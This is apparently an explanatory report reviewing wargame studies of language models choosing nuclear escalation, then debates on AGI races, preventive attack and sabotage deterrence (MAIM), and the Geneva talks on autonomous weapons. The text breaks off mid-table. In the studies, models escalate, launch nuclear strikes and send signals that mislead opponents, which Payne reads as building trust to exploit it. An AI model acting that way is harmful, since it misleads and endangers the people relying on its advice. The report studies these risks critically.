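In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had one language model play the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and a second model described the consequences. The researchers ran the game ten times with each of five models from each of three starting points: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated at first and built up their countries' armed forces, even when the game began in peace.

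About 7% of the actions taken by GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that rewards models for answers people prefer, were nuclear. It once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The rate was only 0.1–0.2% for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but a game could contain hundreds of actions, so GPT-3.5 still averaged about one nuclear action per game. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never took a nuclear action.

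*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, and teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o responded to a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. There were 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9, so the newer models resembled the experts less. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI weapon pick targets. The models were therefore more aggressive than the experts in only some of their choices.

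The models were also poor at imitating different kinds of people. Their choices did not change significantly even when the researchers described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, and Lamparth and colleagues say the simulated team discussions had a "farcical harmony". A military staff that used such a model to play a stubborn enemy leader might therefore get one who is too agreeable.

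### Three models in 21 nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used more capable models and gave them nuclear weapons from the start. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional superpowers resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

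On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a signal and an action. The signal stated the model's intended action, but the model could act differently. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from a scale of 30 actions, which ran from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Each action from the first nuclear signal upwards had a 5–15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps on the scale. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

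Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. At least one side used them in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without a nuclear strike.

These figures are probably somewhat too high. Payne counted every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, but two of the higher rungs are threats of a strategic attack. The figures also seem to include accidental strikes.

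The models made no concessions in about 650 decisions, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action they took was to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did in 6.9% of decisions. After a nuclear signal, threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The signals were often misleading. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but it went further than it had announced in 60–70% of its more serious actions. Payne thinks Claude built trust in order to exploit it. The private reasoning he quotes explains why Claude escalated, but it does not show that Claude had kept its word earlier to gain trust it could exploit.

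### Deadlines and accidents

Nine of the games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons once in six appearances (its game against itself counts as two), and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it used them in all eight of its games and won six. Payne suggests that safety training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance.

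The deadline may not have been the only cause, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the enemy was trying to overthrow the government, and in another it was about to launch a nuclear attack. Payne acknowledges this problem. A better test would run every story both with and without a deadline. He mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the second story in which the game did not enforce a deadline, but he gives no figures.

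The models reached full-scale nuclear war three times, twice by accident. Gemini chose it deliberately by the fourth turn of one game. In the two accidental cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a "final nuclear warning" and a campaign of several tactical strikes, which accidents turned into all-out attacks. Some of the paper's footnotes list the all-out attacks as GPT-5.2's choices, contrary to the explanation in the main text.

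The final warning is one rung below full-scale war, so any accident starts the war. If the chance of an accident is 10% each turn, a state that repeats the warning for five turns has a 41% chance of starting the war. GPT-5.2 never chose full-scale war, but stopping one rung below it offered little protection against starting one by accident.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, 46 in all. Payne's prompts invited models to consider telling the opponent that an escalation had been unintended, but none did, and the opponents treated accidents as deliberate. In the crisis model, each such mistake raises the opponent's p. An explanation might have lowered it again, although opponents might not have believed models that had already bluffed.

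### How the rules encouraged escalation

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher rung on the escalation ladder gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two sides' rungs was larger. A side won outright with a lead of five points. Heavy fighting wore down both sides' forces, but deaths did not affect the score. A concession widened the gap in the opponent's favour, so it is less surprising that no model made one.

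Deadlines strengthened the incentive. A nuclear strike on the last turn gained territory, and the game ended before the other side could retaliate, so the crisis model's F was close to zero. A real enemy could still retaliate after the deadline. In one game, GPT-5.2 was losing a contest for minerals as the deadline arrived. It reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", used a nuclear weapon and won.

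Some of the stories also encouraged a strike. In one, the models read that an enemy attack might be hours away, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that hesitation meant annihilation. This sets p close to 1 and F well below L, so striking is also the better choice in the crisis model. But in one game with this story, Claude pointed out that the intelligence had significant gaps, began by pulling its forces back, and later won.

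Payne argues that the historical setting did not determine the results, because the three models behaved very differently in it. This is a good reason to think the models differ, but all three might have used nuclear weapons much less in a game where nuclear war damaged the winner as much as it would in reality.

### What models recommend when there is no score

Jensen and colleagues asked models for advice on single decisions, without points or further turns. The researchers work at CSIS and at Scale AI, a company that develops military decision systems for the US government. Their benchmark has 151 scenarios: 76 on escalation, 25 on arms control, 25 on whether to build nuclear weapons, and 25 on how to stop another state from building them. They varied which real country was making the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered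 each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

In one escalation scenario, China has destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes. The model can recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. A model that answered at random would choose one of the two nuclear options 40% of the time. Across all the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these nuclear recommendations were threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using nuclear weapons, and no other model did so in more than 1.9% of its answers.

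The country the models advised affected their choices more than the added pressure did. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when they advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. These differences are not necessarily bias, since Pakistan's actual policy is to threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The added pressure came from sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike. It significantly increased the rate for only three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

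When models were given the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed on only 43% of prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is a demanding measure, because a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row on only 44% of prompts. But on 24% of prompts, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A model might therefore advise one officer to make a conventional threat and advise a colleague who asked the same question to make a nuclear one. Staff could discover this inconsistency by asking several times. Consistency would not make the advice safe, however, because Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

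Limiting the models to fixed answers also affected the results. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 19% of answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. In all 14, they proposed to cooperate on certain conditions. In the main test, where Gemini could only answer yes or no, it had refused to cooperate on arms control 69% of the time.

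### Asking in Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested whether the language of a prompt changes a model's decision. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country without nuclear weapons. The instructions said that the leadership expected to win and that there would be no retaliation. In the three versions of the scenario, the model's side was losing badly, level, or so far ahead that it would win without a nuclear strike. Touchent ran each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

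When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were level, it launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs. When launching was the only way to win, the language made little difference (97% in English and 90% in Japanese). Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of English runs and 13% of Japanese runs when it was winning. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

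A Claude model had translated the prompts, so the translation might have caused the difference. To check, Touchent gave Sonnet the same English prompt and told it to reason in either English or Japanese. Sonnet launched 93% of the time when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese, a gap that translation cannot explain. But the rates are fragile, since Sonnet had launched in only 40% of the English runs without any instruction about how to reason.

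In Japanese, Sonnet often wrote about moral costs and civilian deaths, which the prompt had not mentioned. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons may have influenced the models. This is hard to verify, because outsiders cannot inspect the training data and the models almost never mentioned Hiroshima. Switching from English to another language does not always make models more cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in every French run when it was winning, compared with about half of the English ones.

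The study also depended on presenting the decision as a board game. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike. The launch rates therefore describe how the models play a game, and some models might refuse to advise on a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

### Why the rates of nuclear use are so different

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, and its behaviour varied enormously.

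| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used or recommended nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Leader in a contest for territory, no deadline | 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne | Leader in a similar contest with a deadline | 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | Adviser told to win against an enemy that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser asked about one decision, with no score | Under 2% of escalation answers |

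Payne's study and the benchmark differ partly because they count different things. Payne's main figures count games with at least one nuclear strike. The two sides together made about 31 decisions per game on average. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, almost half of all games would include at least one.

Payne's rate is much lower per decision. He lists 28 uses of nuclear weapons before the last turn of a game. If both sides also used them on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 in about 650 decisions, so the true rate is between 4% and 11%. This is still at least twice the highest rate in the benchmark, although Payne's count includes some threats. Nuclear signals, threats and strikes together made up at least 40% of decisions in his games, compared with 8–23% of answers in the benchmark. However, his category also includes milder steps,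 such as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration.

The design of the studies probably explains much of the remaining gap. Payne's models faced an opponent that was also escalating, and they lost territory if they fell behind. In the benchmark, models made one decision at a time, with no reward attached. Payne's models could also choose a limited strike on a military target, while the only nuclear attack available in the benchmark's China scenario was a first strike. The use of real countries in the benchmark may also have reminded the models of those countries' policies. Jensen and colleagues examined a sample of answers and found that a quarter of those for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. No study has changed these features one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

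The benchmark is closer to a staff officer asking a model for advice once, and Payne's games to a long crisis in which leaders keep consulting it. The low rate of nuclear use in the benchmark is only partly reassuring, because a model that recommends a threat today may have to advise again next week, after the enemy has ignored the threat.

### Can better instructions prevent escalation?

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter repeated the game that Rivera and colleagues had designed, using the peaceful opening and a small model, Mistral-7B. Asking the model to write privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57%. In a separate test, lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, cut the score by 48%. The model took about six nuclear actions in ten games with the original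 settings and none in ten games with the de-escalation request.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that it is too early to call for restrictions on language models in national security. Their results show that a careful user can make a model much less aggressive. But the game did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored well. A careless or belligerent user could also make a model more aggressive, perhaps without noticing. For example, an officer who tells a model that defeat is unacceptable may intend this as background information, but it resembles the instructions in Payne's and Touchent's games.

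### Comparisons with people and newer models

None of the studies discussed here can show whether current models are more willing to use nuclear weapons than human leaders would be. Rivera and colleagues write that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious than their models were, but some human teams did use nuclear weapons in the hacking wargames by Schneider and colleagues. Only models played Payne's game, and human players might also have used nuclear weapons under rules that rewarded it. The benchmark has no human answers either. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with experts in the same crisis, but gave neither a nuclear option.

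The models in these studies are also no longer the most capable ones. The newest tested were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their developers have since released successors. Guessing how the successors behave from the older results would be risky, because those results show no simple trend. Claude Sonnet 4 used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games, Sonnet 4.5 never recommended them in the benchmark, and Sonnet 4.6 launched in nearly every English run when Touchent put it in a losing position. The three tests were so different that we can infer little from them about whether Claude became more or less cautious.

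Running the same test on each new model would be more informative. Payne has published his code, and Jensen and colleagues have published their scenarios, so other researchers can do this. They would also need to write some new scenarios, because a model trained on the published ones might recognise the test.

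## Could the race for advanced AI itself lead to war?

Governments also compete over AI as a general source of power. A country with much better AI than its rivals might out-invent them in every field, including war, so its rivals may fear the lead itself. Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly all of it. Fear of losing could make countries build AI faster, which is a problem of arms-race stability. It could also lead one country to attack another's AI industry before that country got too far ahead.

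### Does "arms race" describe it?

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. Suppose the United States helps its companies build data centres because it fears falling behind China. Chinese officials cannot tell whether the computers will run chatbots or design missiles, so China builds more data centres too, and American officials take this as proof that they were right to worry. Both countries can end up less secure although neither meant to threaten the other.

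"Arms race" is still a poor description of much of what is happening. Germany responded to HMS *Dreadnought* by building battleships, which had no civilian use. American AI companies sell to businesses and the public and compete largely with one another, so they would probably keep building even if China stopped. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) called worries about an AI arms race overblown, because armed forces were spending fairly little on AI and adopting it much as they had adopted computers. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, likewise argues that AI is not a countable class of weapons and that the real contest is over industrial inputs.

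*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats three contrasts between AI and nuclear weapons that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison drew in 2023. First, companies lead AI development, whereas governments developed the bomb. Second, AI is digital and needs no large, visible industry. Third, AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. The second contrast has weakened, since the most advanced models now require billions of dollars' worth of hardware in enormous buildings.

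CNAS worried more about a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which each country shortens its tests because it expects the others to do so. It suggests that similar pressure may have hastened the use of poison gas in the First World War. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, describes the same problem among AI companies in his paper for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027, so he thinks cutting corners could soon lead to disasters rather than faulty products.

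In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race could be safer, because it would shorten the dangerous period before AGI arrives, when governments know little about their rivals' abilities and may misjudge them. But a government that thinks it is in a race has good reason to keep its progress secret, so the race may speed up without becoming more open.

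### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later and would rather fight now. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, considers preventive attack the path to conflict most relevant to the AGI race. The usual explanation for such wars is a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a peaceful deal, but one will later have reason to break it, and nobody can enforce it.

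Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 to each of them. State A would have a 0.5 chance of winning a war today, but once State B has better AI, A's chance will fall to 0.2. Fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. If A fights now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4. If A waits, B could expect 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7, from a war, so B will never agree to leave A more than 0.3, which is less than A can expect from fighting now.

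In general, A can expect 0.5 minus its own cost if it fights now, and can hope for at most 0.2 plus B's cost if it waits. So fighting now is better for A whenever

A's cost + B's cost < 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

Both states would gain from a lasting promise by B to leave A 0.45 and keep 0.55, since each expects only 0.4 from fighting today. But once B grew stronger, it could get 0.7 by fighting, so A has no reason to believe the promise. If war cost each side 0.2 instead, fighting now would bring A only 0.3, while B would later concede up to 0.4 to avoid a war. Peace would then be possible, though B might still offer less.

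The example assumes that both states know the odds, that the change is certain and that a war settles the dispute for good. A real war might leave B's researchers and factories intact, so A would face the same danger again a few years later. The example also leaves out anything B could give A before the change. If power shifts slowly, B has years to compensate A, whereas a sudden shift leaves little time. Finally, the example limits A to war or waiting, although A might prefer to steal B's technology.

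Doubt about what AI will do makes war less attractive. If A thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that B's AI will have this effect, A expects its chance of winning to fall by 0.1 rather than 0.3, and war is attractive only if its combined cost is below 0.1. The danger therefore depends on what leaders believe about AI, as Mueller emphasises, and their beliefs may be wrong.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) analysed three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low. According to the newsletter Import AI, a later version of the study finds the danger greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Import AI adds that experts who persuade governments that AI will be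 extremely powerful may help them prepare for it, but may also make them more willing to attack.

Burdette and Demelash also judge that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The drop in the chance of winning is the same in both cases, because a leader whose chance would fall from 0.8 to 0.5 when its rival caught up also loses 0.3. The difference may be in how much harm the attacker would suffer, since a state that already has AGI might be able to attack with little damage to itself, while a state that is falling behind would have to attack a stronger one.

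Nuclear weapons make war far more destructive. James Fearon, whose work made the commitment problem central to the study of war, argues that they also limit what an AI lead could achieve. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the dispute can therefore outbid a stronger one. If AI cannot remove the risk of nuclear war, Fearon sees no case for panicked racing or preventive strikes.

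The argument is persuasive about invasions, but it is weaker if AI could disarm a nuclear power, or if leaders believed it could. It also doesn't rule out attacks far short of war, such as hacking a Chinese data centre.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that this temptation could be a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate them. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

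The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin with espionage to learn what the rival was building. Its agents or hackers could then secretly tamper with the training data or degrade the training, so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, the state could openly attack a data centre's cooling systems or the power stations that supply it. The last step would be to bomb the data centre. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends making these steps clear in advance and building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

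People have proposed such attacks before. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, cites a 2023 *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He wanted an international agreement to stop advanced AI development, backed by a willingness to bomb data centres that broke it. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites Bertrand Russell's thoughts on using the threat of war to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and American plans in the 1960s to attack China's nuclear programme. The United States did neither. Both rivals got the bomb and neither used it to dominate the world, which is a reason to doubt that a preventive attack is as necessary as it can seem at the time, although neither rival had a monopoly on nuclear weapons.

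### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, so enough of a state's weapons must survive to retaliate. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that MAIM could deter as reliably as nuclear weapons do, partly because a state might not know who had sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor a known attacker, because sabotage stops the rival's project before it succeeds, whoever is responsible.

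This answers the objection, but it makes MAIM much less like mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is not reassuring, because the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and was in a much larger war with Iran eight months later. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to respond with, whereas China has hundreds.

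Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so if it thinks it has even a 20% chance of finishing before its rivals can stop it, it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful. Protecting the project would cost money and slow it down, and limited sabotage would warn the state about what might come next. The state might then avoid the riskiest methods. This is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than saying that nobody would try to build superintelligence.

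Deterrence by sabotage also works only if an attacker can destroy the target. Hendrycks and Khoja think today's AI projects are easy targets. The data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the best chips come from a few fragile supply chains. But a trained model is a set of files, so copies stored elsewhere would survive the bombing of one building. Pimpale expects sabotage to work only before the leading country has trained AI systems good enough to extend its lead.

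MAIM would also require data centres to remain vulnerable, as cities must under mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Yet companies have ordinary reasons to keep out hackers, who might steal or damage a model. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

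The crisis model can illustrate this if L is the loss from a rival's dominance and F is what an attacker would suffer in retaliation. Suppose L is 100. If a cyberattack would certainly stop the rival and F is 5, attacking is worthwhile once the chance of dominance exceeds 5%. If only missiles would work and F is 60, the threshold is 60%. Better protection therefore makes an attack less likely, but much more violent if it happens. With weak protection, a government might attack on very little evidence that the rival would become dominant.

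### Red lines and hidden progress

A state that wants to deter an action has to make clear what that action is. Nuclear powers can point to events that everyone would recognise, such as an invasion. The main red line in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from research in which people use AI as an assistant. However, a company could move gradually from one to the other by letting AI choose more of the experiments each month, and even its own staff might find it hard to say when it crossed the line. Hendrycks and Khoja also note that most leading AI companies are planning for such a recursion.

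David Abecassis of MIRI objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if it proved faster. They add that red lines can be vague and still work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no one has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. But a company that is automating its research, unlike an attacker taking down a power grid, may sincerely believe that it has not crossed a line.

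Rivals would also have to notice in time. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that they could easily fail to. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but a better algorithm leaves no such trace. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that needed far less money and equipment than its American competitors. A government could miss a real breakthrough. It could also see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack.

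Arnold expects each side to know that the other might make this mistake. A government that feared an attack on its own project might attack first. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, applied to data centres instead of missiles. Espionage could make things worse, because a spy who checks a rival's progress can also steal the technology, and a government that expects sabotage has reason to publish false information about its own progress.

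Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information raises the risk of conflict, but attribute this to the race rather than to MAIM. They want states to reduce the risk through talks and inspections, including ways to check where AI chips are. They are right that governments would spy on each other and prepare cyberattacks even without MAIM. But a declared policy of sabotage could add to the danger, because a state that shows its rival where its data centres are also shows it what to attack. Inspections would have to reassure states enough to outweigh that risk.

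Mueller describes two ways to discourage attacks on AI projects besides threatening punishment. A state can protect its projects, or it can offer rivals something they would lose by attacking, such as shared technology. Protection is expensive because an attacker can choose the weakest point, which might be a power line or a researcher. Rewards may be more promising than they sound, because China might decide to let American companies do the costly pioneering work, then copy the results and put them to use faster. In that case, sabotage would destroy research that China hoped to copy.

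### Will anyone gain a decisive lead?

All these dangers depend on the belief that one country could pull far ahead. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies, rather than a sprint to a finish line. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, would judge countries by their gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a careful country could overtake a reckless one. If these views are right, a country has no reason to start a war because it has fallen a few months behind.

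Fearon gives reasons to expect delays even if AI becomes brilliant. A superb design for a drone swarm is useless until people build factories, train units and settle thousands of small disputes about how to use it. In 2025, Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s and thought armed forces and economies would then need more than a few years to absorb it. Rivals could use these delays to catch up.

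AI progress has since been faster than such forecasts assumed. In June 2026, Pimpale cited AI discoveries in physics as well as mathematics. IFP, a Washington think tank, found empirical support in a 2026 report for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but also found that nobody knows how much this automation will speed up AI progress. Hendrycks and Khoja's case depends on the size of that speed-up. Wildeford and Delaney had argued that a decisive lead was unlikely because the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that automated research could turn a gap of months into an overwhelming one.

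Suppose automation made AI research ten times faster, and the United States reached that point seven months before China. During that lead, American companies could make as much progress as would previously have taken almost six years. But if testing each new idea still took weeks on scarce chips, research might go only twice as fast, and the same lead would bring 14 months' worth of progress. Even six years' worth of software progress would not give the United States a new fleet or missile shield within seven months.

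Faster progress is therefore stronger evidence against the view that AI will advance slowly than against the view that its benefits will spread fairly evenly, since two countries can both advance very quickly and stay seven months apart. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a continuing disagreement over whether rivals will copy each breakthrough quickly or find it increasingly slow and expensive to catch up. DeepSeek's success supports the first view, but one case from early 2025 is weak evidence of what would happen once AI did the research. Speed also affects the risk of war directly, because it gives governments less time to find out whether a rival's lead is growing before they have to decide how to respond.

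Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever new weapons a rival's AI produced. This would make coming second less frightening and an attack less rewarding. The strategy, which does not depend on winning the race or slowing it down, is called AGI Rideout, after the Cold War practice of building nuclear forces that could ride out an attack. It contradicts MAIM's advice to leave data centres vulnerable. If no country can gain a decisive lead, well-protected data centres are safer, since no country would need to destroy them or be able to do so easily. But if a decisive lead is possible, a rival might see the same protection as preparation for a bid for dominance, and attack before it was finished.

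## What have states agreed about military AI?

No treaty deals specifically with military AI, but armed forces must follow the general laws of war whatever weapon they use. Commanders may attack only military targets, must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military gain, and must do what is feasible to verify a target first. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires the states that joined it to review whether new weapons would be lawful. The United States has not joined, but it reviews its own weapons.

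The UN mission that investigated the Minab strike found reasonable grounds to accuse the United States of a war crime under existing law. This finding supports governments that think no new law is necessary. According to the legal news service Jurist, most governments at the 2026 talks in Geneva disagreed with that view because the existing rules weren't designed for automated targeting. The law requires a commander to weigh civilian harm but doesn't specify how much of that judgment can be left to software. General laws on AI don't settle this either. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used only for military purposes.

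### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have mostly discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The treaty has a general agreement and five protocols, which each set rules for one kind of weapon or hazard, such as landmines. The parties last banned a new type of weapon in 1995, when they prohibited lasers designed to blind people.

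Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to a 2013 decision to hold informal meetings of experts, which met in each of the next three years. A formal Group of Governmental Experts then took over. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a declaration, so the group could spend three years drafting rules without deciding whether they would be legally binding.

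Many governments favour a treaty in two parts. The first would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, for instance because a commander could not predict or limit their effects. The second would restrict the rest, perhaps by limiting where and for how long a weapon may search for targets. Such rules would still allow a gun that protects a warship by shooting down incoming missiles, but would probably prohibit a drone that spent a week searching a city for anyone who looked like a soldier.

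The definition determines how much such a treaty would cover. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A Ukrainian drone that finishes its attack alone after a pilot has marked the target would probably fall outside this definition. Maven and Lavender probably would too, because a person formally approves each strike. The talks therefore mostly leave out the uses of AI that have contributed to the most strikes so far.

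### What the expert group agreed

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. A week later its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it to a preparatory meeting. He called the agreed elements "a monumental result", according to an automatic transcript of the meeting in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements define the weapons, confirm that the laws of war and their prohibitions apply to them, and require human judgement and control so that attacks comply with the law. They also cover responsibility for what the weapons do, and measures to reduce risk from a weapon's design to its use. Those measures are based on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

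Austria's delegate was less pleased, telling the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The Washington Post later identified them as the American and Russian delegations, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement*.

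The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave more of the Post's findings in 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. On the last day, in a closed session with the UN's cameras off and outside observers gone, the US and Russian delegations removed requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably, that users take ethics into account, and that a person review AI-identified targets before a strike. Each country brought about ten lawyers, almost twice the number of diplomats in other delegations, and the smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

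Of these cuts, the one on reviewing targets mattered most for how armies use AI now. The deleted text could have applied to a system like Maven, where the danger is that an officer approves a list of targets without checking it. The requirement that people understand a weapon's likely effects may preserve part of the idea of predictability, but it is easier to satisfy. An officer could meet it while using an unreliable drone, as long as the officer understood that the drone might hit the wrong truck one time in ten.

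The report was not binding, even in its weakened form. The group recommended that the Review Conference, a meeting of all the parties held about every five years, endorse the elements and decide what to do next.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign for a treaty, reported that by August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. On the first day, Russia held up proceedings with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Delegates responded by continuing the talks informally.

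Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter on the laws of war, followed the wording hour by hour. He reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Around a dozen states wanted to finish negotiations within a year. By Thursday evening the important words were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. On Friday afternoon the term "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, and nobody seemed to know what it meant.

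During the night the supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another:

| Stage | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
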